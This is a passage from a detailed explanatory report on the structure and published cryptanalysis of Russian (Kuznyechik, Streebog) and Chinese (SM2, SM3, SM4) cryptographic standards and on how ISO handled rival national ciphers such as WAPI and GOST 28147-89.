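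The AES S-box is also algebraic. It starts from inversion in a finite field, which maps every multiplicative coset of the subfield to another one and so is about as regular as π. The designers of AES then added an unrelated affine map, which breaks this pattern. Perrin knows of no attack on any cipher that has used multiplicative cosets. InfoTeCS was therefore right that algebraic structure in an S-box is normal. But the structure of AES was known from the start, and outsiders have had more than twenty years to attack it. They began to uncover the structure of π only after Streebog had become a national standard. Streebog also lacks both a step comparable to the affine map in AES and a linear layer in a different field. Perrin thought including one or the other would have been more cautious.

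### An attack that uses the structure

In July 2025, Stanica, Dutta and Mandal announced a practical way to tell the output of nine-round Kuznyechik from random data, using about 2³³ pairs of chosen inputs, in *Extended c-differential distinguishers of full 9 and reduced-round Kuznyechik cipher*. This would have been evidence of a weakness in the full cipher, but the version they tested lacked the key addition before the first S-box layer. An attacker can therefore compute the whole first round without knowing the key, so the nine rounds are in effect eight.

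The statistical evidence was also weak. The strongest patterns appeared 1.7 times as often as expected, and the lowest corrected p-value was 0.00185. A revised version, *Extended Differential Cryptanalysis of Kuznyechik* (Stănică, Dutta and Mandal, 2025), calls the nine-round experiment exploratory because the team chose the final settings after a preliminary screening. When researchers try many settings and keep the promising ones, some will look non-random by chance.

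The revision does contain a solid attack on two rounds, which starts from a regularity that follows directly from the TKlog formula. Multiplying an input αⁱ⁺¹⁷ʲ by α, the byte 02, raises i by one and leaves j unchanged. The only part of the output that depends on i is κ(16 − i), which becomes κ(15 − i). When i is odd, 16 − i is also odd, so subtracting 1 removes the 1 from the sum that defines κ, and the output changes by 12 in hexadecimal. There are 8 odd values of i from 1 to 15 and 15 values of j, so multiplying by 02 changes the output by this amount for 120 of the 256 inputs. A random S-box would be expected to have about one such input.

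Stănică and colleagues multiply in Kuznyechik's field, where the pattern is weaker. Multiplying by 02 gives the same result in both fields for half of all bytes, and results that differ by a constant for the rest, which splits the 120 inputs into groups of 64 and 56. But 64 out of 256 is still high compared with the worst case of 8 for π under ordinary differences, where the attacker adds a constant to the input instead of multiplying it.

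Kuznyechik adds a key byte before it applies π, so which pairs of inputs show the pattern depends on that byte, and the attacker can infer the byte from the outputs. The attack on two rounds uses the multiplier 04 and recovers the full 256-bit key from at most 240,669 encryptions. It fails no more than 1 per cent of the time.

The method's advantage shrinks quickly as rounds are added. The multiplication trick works only at the first S-box layer, and after that the attacker has to follow ordinary differences. Among the patterns the team searched, the best multiplicative ones were about 37 times as likely as the best ordinary ones after two rounds, 24 times after three, and only 3 times after four. So π's structure does help an attacker, but so far only against versions of Kuznyechik with so few rounds that they were already weak.

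### The best attacks do not need π's structure

Much stronger attacks on reduced-round Kuznyechik would work about as well with a different S-box. *A Meet in the Middle Attack on Reduced Round Kuznyechik* (AlTawy and Youssef, 2015) reached five rounds by computing forwards from the input and backwards from the output and comparing the results in between. Biryukov, Khovratovich and Perrin hold the current record of seven rounds with *Multiset-Algebraic Cryptanalysis of Reduced Kuznyechik, Khazad, and secret SPNs*. Their attack exploits the limit on how much each round can raise the cipher's algebraic degree, and it works even on ciphers whose S-boxes are secret. They say it cut Kuznyechik's security margin from four rounds to two, though the attack is far from practical.

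Some newer attacks assume easier conditions for the attacker. Kiryukhin's *Related-key attack on 5-round Kuznyechik* describes a practical attack that uses encryptions under 2¹⁶ keys related in known ways. It works on a version with two steps of key mixing instead of the real cipher's eight. Kumar, Dutta and Mandal (2026), in *Integral Distinguishers and a 4-Round Key-Recovery Attack on Kuznyechik*, encrypt 256 blocks that differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value. After two rounds, the exclusive-or of all 256 results is zero, as it would be with any S-box that is a permutation. They extend this property to attack four rounds without the first key addition. Both attacks cover fewer rounds than the record of seven.

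The most advanced work on Streebog looks for preimages. *Improved MITM Cryptanalysis on Streebog* (Hua, Dong and colleagues, 2022) used an automatic search to find the best place to split the function into a forward and a backward part. The resulting attack reached 8.5 of 12 rounds for the 512-bit version, where a half round includes only some of a round's steps. It takes about 2⁴⁹⁸ steps, a small saving over the 2⁵¹² needed for plain guessing. *Diving Deep into the Preimage Security of AES-like Hashing* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) improved the attacks on 7.5 and 8.5 rounds but did not extend them to more rounds. Collision attacks reach 7.5 rounds of the 512-bit version and 6.5 of the 256-bit one.

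One attack does work on all twelve rounds. In *The Usage of Counter Revisited*, Guo, Jean and colleagues (2014) showed how to find a second message with the same 512-bit fingerprint as a given one in about 2²⁶⁶ steps instead of 2⁵¹². Streebog counts how much of the message it has processed and feeds the count i into each step to make each step different, so that an attacker can't reuse work from one in another. But it adds the count with a plain exclusive-or, which allowed Guo and colleagues to rewrite each step so that i enters once at the start and once at the end of a function that doesn't otherwise depend on it. Between two neighbouring steps, only i ⊕ (i + 1) remains, and its values repeat: 1, 3, 1, 7, 1, 3, 1, 15, and so on. Identical long runs of steps therefore recur, and the attacker can reuse material prepared for one run wherever that run appears again.

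π plays no part in this. The attack treats the function inside each step as a perfect black box, so a better S-box would not have prevented it.

The attack formally counts as a break, and Streebog's designers had explicitly claimed that the function resists such attacks, but it poses no practical danger. It takes as few as 2²⁶⁶ steps only if the original message has at least 2²⁵⁹ blocks, or close to 10⁷⁸. For a one-terabyte file, it still takes more than 2⁴⁸⁰ steps. The older design that underlies America's SHA-2 hash functions has much the same weakness with very long messages, so the faulty counter mainly deprived Streebog of an advantage it was supposed to have.

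| Target | Attack | Rounds | Cost and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuznyechik | Stănică and colleagues, key recovery | 2 of 9 | up to 240,669 encryptions |
| Kuznyechik | Kumar and colleagues, key recovery | 4 of 9 | several sets of 256 chosen blocks; no first key addition |
| Kuznyechik | Kiryukhin, related keys | 5 of 9 | 2³² steps, 2¹⁶ related keys; shortened key schedule |
| Kuznyechik | AlTawy and Youssef, key recovery | 5 of 9 | about 2¹⁴⁰ steps, 2¹¹³ chosen blocks |
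| Kuznyechik | Biryukov and colleagues, key recovery | 7 of 9 | impractical |
| Streebog-256 | Hua and colleagues, preimage | 6.5 of 12 | 2²⁰⁹ steps, 2¹⁶⁰ memory |
| Streebog-512 | Hua and colleagues, preimage | 8.5 of 12 | about 2⁴⁹⁸ steps, 2²⁸⁸ memory |
| Streebog-512 | Guo and colleagues, second preimage | 12 of 12 | 2²⁶⁶ steps; message of 2²⁵⁹ blocks |

### Could the constants hide something?

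A trapdoor could also be hidden in Streebog's twelve 512-bit constants, for which the standard gave no explanation either. In *Watch Your Constants* (2014), AlTawy and Youssef built a "malicious Streebog" that differs from the real one only in these constants, and they produced a collision for all twelve rounds. They solved three stretches of four rounds each, then chose the constants so that the three solutions fit together. A designer who had done this in secret would have known two colliding messages from the start.

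The Russian side responded with *Note on Streebog Constants Origin*, in which Rudskoy explained that the designers had produced the constants by running twelve short texts in ordinary language through a function much like Streebog itself. Anyone can repeat the calculation. A dishonest designer could still have tried many texts and kept the most convenient, so the explanation doesn't exclude a trapdoor that works with, say, one set of constants in a billion. But it makes it very implausible that the real Streebog was built like the malicious version, which needs constants with specific values, because a designer can't choose the values that hashing a phrase will produce.

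The designers have offered no such recipe for π.

### Trapdoor, shortcut or search?

The structure in π has at least three possible explanations: a deliberate trapdoor, an unexplained choice made for efficiency, or a poorly documented search.

The case for a trapdoor rests mostly on secrecy. An intelligence service wrote the algorithms, gave an account of π that doesn't match the arithmetic, and published Streebog's matrix in a form that hid its connection with π. But researchers have searched since 2019 without finding a way to exploit the connection, and the designers used a different field in Kuznyechik, which would be odd if π was meant to serve a trapdoor in that cipher. If a trapdoor of this kind exists, it is more likely to be in Streebog. Building one on this structure would also have been risky. Three academics began to uncover the pattern by looking at a picture, and a foreign intelligence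 service could have done the same and used the weakness against the Russian agencies that rely on these algorithms.

Efficiency would explain why the designers chose a TKlog, but not why they said nothing about it. They may have meant to keep the compact circuit for Russian chip makers, but there is no evidence that anyone used such a circuit before outsiders published their own.

An undocumented search for π fits the record best. In slides for a 2019 conference, Perrin quotes a 2015 paper by Saarinen and Brumley, who say the designers combined "various building blocks" at random until they had a permutation that was good enough. If those blocks included finite-field logarithms, such a search could well have produced π. In that case, the designers' later denial of any secret structure may have been in bad faith, or the people answering questions in 2018 may not have known what had happened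 in 2007.

The Russian side has shown signs of confusion. According to the same slides, the designers told an ISO meeting in June 2018 that they had not used the 2015 decomposition, and three months later a Russian cryptographer told a workshop that it was correct. The designers also suggested that cryptographers did not care where such parameters came from before the American contest for a new hash function, which began in 2007. This is hard to accept, because Martin Hellman and his colleagues were looking for hidden patterns in the S-boxes of DES in 1976, and the designers of AES justified theirs before that cipher became a standard.

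The three readings can overlap, since a designer may search at random within a family chosen for its small circuits. Perrin says that he doesn't know whether π is a backdoor and doesn't think that users need to know. They need to know whether the structure can lead to an attack, and the danger is the same if it got there by mistake. He adds that a third party could have tampered with the process that generated the S-box, in which case the designers could be sincere and still wrong about their own algorithm.

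## How do China's SM2, SM3 and SM4 work, and how well have they held up?

China's block cipher SM4 also has an S-box that its specification lists without explanation. Cryptographers worked out its structure too, and found that it uses the same operation as the AES S-box. SM4, the hash function SM3 and the signature scheme SM2 all closely resemble Western designs, so much of this section describes what the Chinese designers changed.

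### SM4, one word at a time

Lü Shuwang invented the cipher, then called SMS4, to protect wireless networks. It became part of China's wireless standard in 2003, and the government published the full specification in 2006. Tse and Wong (2017), in *The SM4 Blockcipher Algorithm And Its Modes Of Operations*, give an English description. The cipher splits a 128-bit block into four 32-bit words, X₀ to X₃, and each of its 32 rounds computes one new word:

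Xᵢ₊₄ = Xᵢ ⊕ T(Xᵢ₊₁ ⊕ Xᵢ₊₂ ⊕ Xᵢ₊₃ ⊕ rkᵢ)

Here rkᵢ is the round key, also 32 bits long. The function T replaces each of the four bytes of its input using the S-box, which gives a word B, and then mixes B with rotated copies of itself:

L(B) = B ⊕ (B ⋘ 2) ⊕ (B ⋘ 10) ⊕ (B ⋘ 18) ⊕ (B ⋘ 24)

The sign ⋘ means rotating the 32 bits left by the given number of places. After round 32, the last four words, in reverse order, form the encrypted block.

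The standard includes a test example in which the block and the key are both 01234567 89ABCDEF FEDCBA98 76543210 in hexadecimal. The first round key is then F12186F9, and the first round goes like this:

1. Combining the last three words of the block by exclusive-or gives 01234567, and combining that with the round key gives F002C39E.
2. The S-box turns the bytes F0, 02, C3 and 9E into 18, E9, 92 and B1.
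3. L turns 18E992B1 into 26D99622.
4. Combining this with the first word of the block, 01234567, gives the new word 27FAD345.

SM4 decrypts with the same procedure it uses to encrypt, but with the round keys in reverse order. This works because XORing a word with the same value twice restores it. SM4 therefore doesn't need an inverse S-box, unlike AES, as *A Lightweight ISA Extension for AES and SM4* (2020) points out.

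The key schedule works almost like encryption, but with a simpler version of L and a constant in each round. Byte j of the constant for round i is 7 × (4i + j) modulo 256, a rule that leaves the designers very little room to hide anything. Before the first round, the schedule also combines the key with four fixed words, beginning with A3B1BAC6, whose origin nobody has explained. These words can't do much harm either, because they only change which key gives which encryption function. Any other choice would give the same set of 2¹²⁸ functions.

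### The S-box and its short formula

The explanation of the S-box came in 2007 from Liu, Ji and colleagues, in *Analysis of the SMS4 block cipher*. It is often credited to outsiders, but one of the seven authors appears to be Lü Shuwang himself. The formula is:

S(x) = A·(A·x ⊕ D3)⁻¹ ⊕ D3

The −1 stands for inversion in the field of 256 elements defined by the polynomial X⁸ + X⁷ + X⁶ + X⁵ + X⁴ + X² + 1, with 0 counted as its own inverse. A is an eight-by-eight matrix of bits. Its top row is 11010011 (D3 in hexadecimal), and each further row is the one above it rotated one place to the right. When A multiplies a byte, each bit of the result is 1 if the byte and the corresponding row both have ones in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise.

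The first byte in the test example was F0. A·F0 is D2, and D2 ⊕ D3 = 01, which is its own inverse. A·01 is CB, and CB ⊕ D3 = 18, which matches the published table. For the input 0, the formula inverts D3 to get 93. A·93 is 05, and 05 ⊕ D3 = D6, the table's first entry.

AES also uses inversion, but with a different field polynomial and an affine map only after the inversion, whereas SM4 has one before and after it. Since all fields with 256 elements are the same up to a linear relabelling, a chip can use one inversion circuit for both ciphers. *A Lightweight ISA Extension for AES and SM4* describes a design in which SM4's S-box has its own layer of 27 gates before the shared core and another of 38 after it.

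Perrin's counting argument about the Russian S-box also applies to SM4's. There are about 2⁷⁰ affine permutations of a byte, so at most about 2¹⁴⁰ S-boxes consist of an inversion between two of them. The probability that a random permutation has this form is at most about 2⁻¹⁵⁴⁴. SM4's S-box has it, so it is clearly not random. But a short formula is suspicious mainly when the designers deny having used one, and there is no record of SM4's designers saying that its S-box was random.

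SM4's designers did not publish their reasoning until 2016, ten years after the specification, when they set it out in a Chinese-language overview. In *Some results on cryptanalysis of SMS4 block cipher* (2010), Zhang, Su and colleagues had already inferred much of the thinking behind the linear transformation L from its mathematical properties.

The design considerations that Tse and Wong pass on list the S-box's properties without giving its formula. For any change to the input, a given change in the output occurs for at most 4 of the 256 inputs, compared with 8 for the Russian π. The largest entry in the linear approximation table is 16, compared with 28 for π. AES has the same two values as SM4, as expected, because both S-boxes are built on inversion. Tse and Wong also report that writing the S-box as a single polynomial takes 255 terms, the most possible. They present this as a sign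 of complexity, which overstates the case because a much shorter description exists. The many terms come from the affine map applied before the inversion. AES has no affine map at that step and needs only nine terms.

SM4 also inherits the algebraic weakness of inversion, which can be described with quadratic equations alone. Liu, Ji and colleagues used this to rewrite SM4 as part of a larger cipher that works entirely in the field of 256 elements, as others had done for AES. Solving the resulting equations would reveal the key, but nobody has done this for either cipher. Two studies summarised by Tse and Wong found SM4 harder to attack this way than AES.

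### How far attacks on SM4 reach

The strongest attacks on SM4 are linear: they exploit slight correlations of the kind recorded in a linear approximation table. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *New Linear Cryptanalysis of Chinese Commercial Block Cipher*, found a three-round correlation that could be chained to itself and extended it to 20 rounds. They then recovered key bits in the surrounding rounds to attack 24 of the cipher's 32 rounds. According to Tse and Wong, the attack takes about 2¹²²·⁶ encryptions and the same number of known blocks, whereas trying every key takes 2¹²⁸ encryptions. Fu and Jin (2022), in *Improved linear cryptanalysis on 25-round SMS4*, attacked one more round, and no later paper seems to have gone further.

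Differential attacks track how a difference between two inputs changes as it passes through a cipher. An attacker can use a path only if it is likely enough to occur among the available blocks, and SM4, which has 128-bit blocks, has only 2¹²⁸ of them. In 2011 Su and colleagues published a path through 19 rounds of SM4 with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁴. Another team later found one with a probability of 2⁻¹²³ but could not tell whether that was the maximum. In *Exploring the Optimal Differential Characteristics of SM4* (2024), Li and Sun turned the question into a large logic problem for a computer solver and showed that no 19-round path has a higher probability. The best 20-round path has a probability of 2⁻¹³⁰, which is too low to use.

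They also proved that any such path through the whole cipher includes at least 32 S-boxes whose inputs differ. Each one lowers the path's probability by a factor of at least 2⁶, so no single path has a probability above 2⁻¹⁹². This is strong evidence of security but not a proof, because the probabilities of many unlikely paths between the same two differences could add up. If the attacker can also compare encryptions under related keys, the minimum over 19 rounds rises from 18 such S-boxes to 28, so SM4's fairly elaborate key schedule seems to help against these attacks.

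Li and Sun (2025) found that an attack using the best path, found in their earlier paper, would take more work than trying every key because it could rule out too few wrong pairs early. They then searched for paths with the same probability but more convenient end points, and used one to attack 23 rounds. This attack needs slightly more data than earlier 23-round attacks but less time and memory.

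Practical attacks break far fewer rounds. Liu, Ji and colleagues broke ten rounds with about 2¹⁸ operations, using an integral attack like the one on Kuznyechik described earlier. They also built variants of SM4 with 2⁶⁴ weak keys, which they took as a sign that the design was fragile. Other early critics found inputs for which the round function, which is meant to be non-linear, behaves linearly. They argued that this could reduce the cipher's effective rounds by four.

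SM4's security margin is now seven of its 32 rounds, or 22 per cent. Sun, List and Zhang (2026), in slides for a cryptography conference, report that the best key-recovery attack on AES with a 128-bit key reaches seven of ten rounds, which leaves a margin of three rounds, or 30 per cent. But an SM4 round uses four S-boxes and an AES round uses sixteen, so SM4's seven remaining rounds contain 28 S-boxes and AES's three contain 48.

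Tse and Wong conclude the opposite, that SM4 has the larger margin, because attacks exist on all rounds of AES. However, some of those attacks apply only to the versions with longer keys and assume that the attacker can obtain encryptions under related keys. The attack on the 128-bit version is a well-organised search through all the keys that reduces the work by a factor of about four. It formally counts as a break, but it is very weak evidence of how many rounds AES can spare.

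### SM3 is a reinforced SHA-256

Xiaoyun Wang, who led the design of SM3, is best known for finding collisions in the older hash function MD5 and for the first collision attack on SHA-1. An English specification submitted to the IETF, which writes internet standards, says SM3 has "a more complex step function and stronger message dependency than SHA-256".

Both functions cut the message into 512-bit blocks and mix each of them into a running value of 256 bits, which they treat as eight 32-bit words, A to H. Each block takes 64 steps. A step computes a new A and a new E and moves the other words along by one place. In SM3, step j does the following, where + is addition modulo 2³²:

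- u = ((A ⋘ 12) + E + Tⱼ) ⋘ 7
- new A = FF(A, B, C) + D + (u ⊕ (A ⋘ 12)) + (Wⱼ ⊕ Wⱼ₊₄)
- new E = P(GG(E, F, G) + H + u + Wⱼ), where P(x) = x ⊕ (x ⋘ 9) ⊕ (x ⋘ 17)

The function first expands the 16-word message block into 68 words, Wⱼ. Tⱼ is a constant, and FF and GG each combine three words bit by bit.

| | SHA-256 | SM3 |
|---|---|---|
| Message words in each step | one, which enters both new words | two, Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₄ |
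| Stretching the message | additions, rotations and shifts | exclusive-or and rotations only |
| Combining three words | the same two functions throughout | exclusive-or for 16 steps, then as in SHA-256 |
| Extra mixing of the new E | none | the function P |
| Step constants | 64, from cube roots of prime numbers | two, rotated by one more bit at each step |
| End of the block | adds the old running value | combines it by exclusive-or |

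SM3's most important change from SHA-256 is probably that each step uses a second message word. To find a collision, an attacker usually introduces a small difference through a few message words and then uses later words to cancel it. A difference in Wⱼ enters at step j in SHA-256, but in SM3 it also enters four steps earlier, so the attacker has more to cancel.

SM3's constants are a weaker choice than SHA-256's. SM3 gets each step's constant by rotating one of two fixed values, so a simplified version with exclusive-or in place of addition shows a regular rotational pattern that SHA-256 doesn't. The additions in the real function disrupt this pattern. The specification also doesn't explain where the two values and the starting value came from. AlTawy and Youssef's malicious version of Streebog shows that a designer can use constants to hide a weakness, but they had 6,144 bits of constants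 to choose, and SM3's two step constants contain only 64.

Published collisions for SM3 reach just 20 of its 64 steps. Researchers found these practical collisions in 2013, and they also reached 24 steps in the easier setting where the attacker can choose the starting values.

Preimage attacks cover more steps but save very little work. *Preimage and pseudo-collision attacks on step-reduced SM3 hash function* (2013) describes an attack on 29 steps that takes 2²⁴⁵ operations and one on 30 steps that takes 2²⁵¹·¹, against 2²⁵⁶ for plain guessing. *Improved preimage and pseudo-collision attacks on SM3 hash function* (Zou and Dong, 2018) reaches 32 of SM3's 64 steps.

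*Improved boomerang attacks on SM3*, by Bai, Yu and colleagues, also gives results for up to 37 steps. A boomerang attack looks for four related inputs whose outputs cancel in a way that would be very hard to achieve with a random function. This takes about 2³¹·⁴ operations for 34 steps and 2⁹³ for 37. The attack applies to the processing of a single block and doesn't yield collisions or preimages, so it is mostly useful as a warning of how far non-random behaviour extends.

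The record for collision attacks on SHA-256 stood at 31 of its 64 steps for more than a decade. In 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues raised it to 37 in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*. Li, Liu and colleagues raised it to 38 in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* and produced an actual collision for 36 steps. In November, Porechna, Benisek and colleagues described a 39-step attack in *Free State Words, Claws and Lists*. It takes one megabyte of memory and the equivalent of about 2⁹⁸·⁷ hash computations, compared with about 2¹²⁸ for a brute-force search.

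By these numbers, SM3 has a margin of 44 steps against collisions and SHA-256 has 25, but that isn't enough to conclude that SM3 is stronger. The second message word may well make SM3 harder to attack, but attacks on SHA-256 seemed stuck at 31 steps until researchers used better search programs. No one seems to have published a comparable effort against SM3 with the tools of 2026.

### SM2 signatures

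Signatures are the part of SM2 that matters most for checking records. As in the Russian scheme, the signer's secret is a number d and the public key is the point Q = dP, where the fixed point P generates q points. To sign a message:

1. Hash the signer's identity, the curve's parameters and the public key Q with SM3. Then hash the result together with the message to get a number e.
2. Choose a fresh secret random number k, compute the point kP, and call its x-coordinate x.
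3. Compute r = e + x modulo q.
4. Compute s = (k − rd) / (1 + d) modulo q, where dividing means multiplying by the inverse.

The signature is the pair (r, s). In a few rare cases, such as when r or s is 0, the signer starts again with a new k.

The verifier recomputes e, works out the point sP + (r + s)Q, and accepts the signature if e plus the x-coordinate of this point equals r modulo q. This works because Q is dP:

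sP + (r + s)Q = (s + rd + sd)P = (s(1 + d) + rd)P

By step 4, s(1 + d) equals k − rd, so the expression reduces to kP, the point the signer started from, and its x-coordinate is x. A forger who doesn't know d would have to find r and s that satisfy this relation some other way, and no practical method is known.

ECDSA, the American standard, combines the same values differently. It sets r = x and s = (e + rd) / k. The verifier computes (e/s)P + (r/s)Q, which is again kP.

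SM2 differs from ECDSA in three small ways. First, an ECDSA signer has to divide by a new k for each signature, and the verifier has to divide by s. An SM2 signer can compute the inverse of 1 + d once and reuse it, and the verifier doesn't divide by anything modulo q. Second, anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature (r, s) into another valid one by replacing s with q − s, since a point and its mirror image have the same x-coordinate, but this doesn't work with SM2. Third, SM2 hashes the public key along with the message, which basic ECDSA doesn't do. This makes it harder to take an existing signature and construct another key under which it would be valid.

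SM2 shares ECDSA's greatest practical danger. If k leaks, anyone can compute the secret key as d = (k − s) / (r + s). Two signatures made with the same k also reveal d. In ECDSA, a repeated k is visible as a repeated r, while in SM2 an observer must first subtract e from r, which is easy for anyone who has the messages. A state that supplied the random-number generator could therefore forge signatures even if SM2 itself had no flaw. A general advance against elliptic curves, a worry that resurfaced in 2026, would weaken SM2, ECDSA and the Russian scheme alike.

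### Where the SM2 curve came from

SM2's curve has the form y² = x³ + ax + b modulo a prime p, and two of these three numbers, p and a, are easy to explain. The prime is 2²⁵⁶ − 2²²⁴ − 2⁹⁶ + 2⁶⁴ − 1, a form that makes arithmetic fast, and a is −3, a common choice for the same reason. America's most widely used curve, P-256, also has a = −3 and a prime of this type. The base point P seems unlikely to contain a deliberate weakness, because the curve has a prime number of points, which makes the discrete-logarithm problem equally hard for every starting point.

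That leaves b, a 256-bit number that begins 28E9FA9E in hexadecimal and has no published explanation. DiSSECT's *OSCAA SM2*, an entry in a Czech database of standard curves, says the standard recommends the curve without specifying how it was generated or what security conditions it had to meet. Developers of the open-source library Crypto++ found the parameters in a one-page document in Chinese.

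The first part of the SM2 standard, *Information security technology*, has an appendix on generating curve parameters pseudo-randomly and verifying them afterwards. In such methods, the designer feeds a seed into a hash function, derives the curve from the output, and publishes the seed so that anyone can repeat the calculation. Oddly, no seed is public for the curve the standard recommends, so outsiders cannot reproduce its coefficient b.

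It is debatable how much a seed would help. P-256 has one, and anyone can use it to recompute the curve's b, but the NSA, which supplied the seed, has never explained where it came from. A designer who secretly knew how to break one curve in a billion could find a breakable one by trying about a billion values of b with SM2's approach, or about a billion seeds with P-256's. A published seed does prevent a designer from directly constructing a curve with special properties and presenting it as random, a protection SM2 lacks. Anyone can at least check that SM2's curve avoids the known weak types.

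DiSSECT adds that China has authorised SM2 at all levels, including "core" cryptography. This is hard to reconcile with the Cryptography Law, under which the published SM algorithms count only as commercial cryptography. If the claim is right, it would be a good reason to trust the curve.

### Who has examined them

Nobody has published a trapdoor in SM2, SM3 or SM4, or an undisclosed structure like the one in the Russian S-box π. SM4's S-box had an undisclosed structure until 2007, but the structure was a familiar one, and its inventor apparently helped to reveal it. How reassuring this is depends on who has examined the algorithms, and that differs a lot among the three.

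SM4 drew plenty of foreign attention early on. Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and George Ledin translated the specification into English in 2008. That year, Kim and colleagues in South Korea and Etrog and Robshaw in France published attacks on 22 rounds. Toz and Dunkelman in Belgium rechecked an earlier attack on 16 rounds and found it would take about 2¹³² encryptions, more than trying every key. The newer work comes mainly from China. Li and Sun of Shandong University presented their 2024 paper at ICISC, a smaller conference than those that tend to publish the best-known results on AES and SHA-2.

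SM3 has had less scrutiny. Cryptographers in Austria and Canada studied it in the years after its release, but most of the later attacks are by Chinese researchers, and Zou and Dong published theirs in Chinese. Wang, who designed SM3, also co-wrote the boomerang paper, which contains some of the furthest-reaching results against it. That shows openness, but it doesn't replace independent analysis. The specifications can also make outside review harder. Crypto++'s developers complained that the main English document on SM2 lacked information and had broken links to the standards it relied on.

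| Algorithm | Best published result | Reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM4 | Fu and Jin, key recovery | 25 of 32 rounds | theoretical |
| SM4 | Liu, Liang and colleagues, key recovery | 24 of 32 rounds | 2¹²²·⁶ encryptions and known blocks |
| AES-128 | key recovery, as listed by Sun and colleagues | 7 of 10 rounds | theoretical |
| SM3 | collision, 2013 | 20 of 64 steps | practical |
| SM3 | Zou and Dong, preimage | 32 of 64 steps | theoretical |
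| SHA-256 | Li, Liu and colleagues, collision | 36 of 64 steps | practical |
| SHA-256 | Porechna and colleagues, collision | 39 of 64 steps | about 2⁹⁸·⁷ |

By contrast, AES has had more than 25 years of cryptanalysis, according to Sun and colleagues, who call it probably the most widely deployed block cipher. Porechna and colleagues developed their attack on weakened SHA-256 through HashSmash, a public board where anyone can submit attacks on weakened hash functions and an automated judge runs the experiments. At least four teams improved the attacks in 2026 alone.

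Some of the best of that work came from China. Zhang and colleagues, who extended the SHA-256 collision attack to 37 steps, are at Shandong University. Chinese cryptographers have a strong professional incentive to break an American standard, and they have published what they found. American researchers seem to have published far less on SM3. Chinese officials can therefore consult experts at home who have spent years attacking SHA-256, while American officials would have fewer such experts to consult about SM3.

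## When have standards bodies accepted or refused a rival's cipher?

International standards bodies have several times had to decide whether to endorse a cipher from a government that many of their members distrust. Most of these decisions fell to a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee has an information security subcommittee, SC 27, whose working group WG 2 handles cryptography. WG 2 has rejected ciphers from the American NSA and from Russia, and has accepted all five of China's published algorithms.

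### How ISO adopts an algorithm

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. They send experts to WG 2, which meets every six months. Dunkelman explains in *Adventures in Cryptographic Standardization* that a country can send as many experts as it likes, but their votes are only advisory. In the formal ballots, each country has one vote.

A proposal usually begins with a study period, in which WG 2 asks whether anyone needs the algorithm, how secure it is and how it compares with those already standardised. The experts then revise a draft until they think it is ready for the national bodies to vote on. A country that votes no must give its reasons. ISO aims for consensus, which it defines as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues. When consensus is in doubt, approval by two-thirds may be enough. Later drafts need 75 per cent of the votes cast, according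 to ISO's bulletin *ISO Update* of January 2026.

Many national bodies have no cryptographers who could assess a cipher, so they abstain or approve by default. This gives a lot of influence to the few countries that have such cryptographers.

A draft of the general part of the encryption series, ISO/IEC (2020), has one annex of criteria for ciphers in the series and another of criteria for deleting them. In practice, much of the argument has been about how long outsiders have studied an algorithm and whether it has a design rationale, a document in which the designers explain their choices and describe the attacks they tried. A design rationale saves outsiders from repeating failed attacks and gives them a claim to measure new attacks against.

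### WAPI and its secret cipher

China's first attempt went to a different subcommittee, SC 6, which handles telecommunications. WAPI, China's 2003 security standard for wireless networks, relied on the block cipher now called SM4, which was then secret. According to the news report *ISO rejects China's WAPI wireless security protocol*, the Chinese government once proposed forcing foreign companies to license WAPI. In 2004, China agreed not to make WAPI mandatory and took it to ISO instead.

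WAPI competed with 802.11i, an AES-based standard from the IEEE, the engineers' association that writes the Wi-Fi standards. A meeting in Germany in early 2005 ended in a quarrel over whether WAPI still qualified for ISO's fast track. China resubmitted it that autumn, and the ballot on ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005) ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006. China declassified WAPI's cipher only in January 2006, as Ellinger (2006) noted in a talk at Stanford, so outsiders had about two months to study it before voting closed.

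WAPI had the support of 22 per cent of the members, while 86 per cent supported 802.11i. WAPI got 8 votes and 802.11i got 24, according to CERNET, the Chinese education and research network. InformationWeek reported that some members objected in their comments that China had developed WAPI in a relatively closed process.

The Chinese industry group behind WAPI called the result unacceptable. It said it had 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled ISO's members, and it accused Intel of dominating the process, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. It also said 802.11i had hundreds of loopholes. *ISO Says “No” to WAPI, China is Not Amused* reports that the group announced an appeal to ISO.

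WAPI might well have lost even if its cipher had been published. Wi-Fi makers had already settled on 802.11i, and a member of the IEEE's working group said that nobody outside the group had proposed an amendment to 802.11 before. But because the cipher was secret, countries had a good technical reason to vote no, whatever their commercial interests.

### GOST 28147-89

In 2010 Russia proposed adding its Soviet-era cipher, GOST 28147-89 (now Magma), to ISO's block-cipher standard, 18033-3. At the time, nobody had published an attack on all 32 rounds of the cipher that worked for any single key and was faster than trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys. The Japanese cryptographer Takanori Isobe published one in February 2011.

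Isobe exploited the cipher's simple key schedule, in which rounds 25 to 32 use the same eight pieces of key as rounds 17 to 24, in reverse order. If the two halves of the block are equal after round 24, the last eight rounds undo the eight before them, and the output reveals the block as it stood after round 16. This happens for about one block in 2³², so an attacker with 2³² known blocks can expect to have one for which the cipher effectively has only 16 rounds. The attack takes about 2²²⁴ steps and 2⁶⁴ units of memory.

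In 2012 Itai Dinur, Orr Dunkelman and Adi Shamir cut the memory to 2³⁶. They also found a faster attack for someone who has the encryptions of all 2⁶⁴ possible blocks. It works like this:

1. One of these blocks will probably come out of the first eight rounds unchanged. The next 16 rounds use the same eight pieces of key in the same order, so the block is still unchanged after round 24.
2. For this block, the attacker knows both what the eight pieces do in order (nothing) and what they do in reverse (produce the encrypted block). Each fact gives 64 bits of information, which together narrow the 2²⁵⁶ keys down to about 2¹²⁸.
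3. The attacker doesn't know which block it is and has to try all 2⁶⁴, so the total is about 2⁶⁴ × 2¹²⁸ = 2¹⁹² steps.

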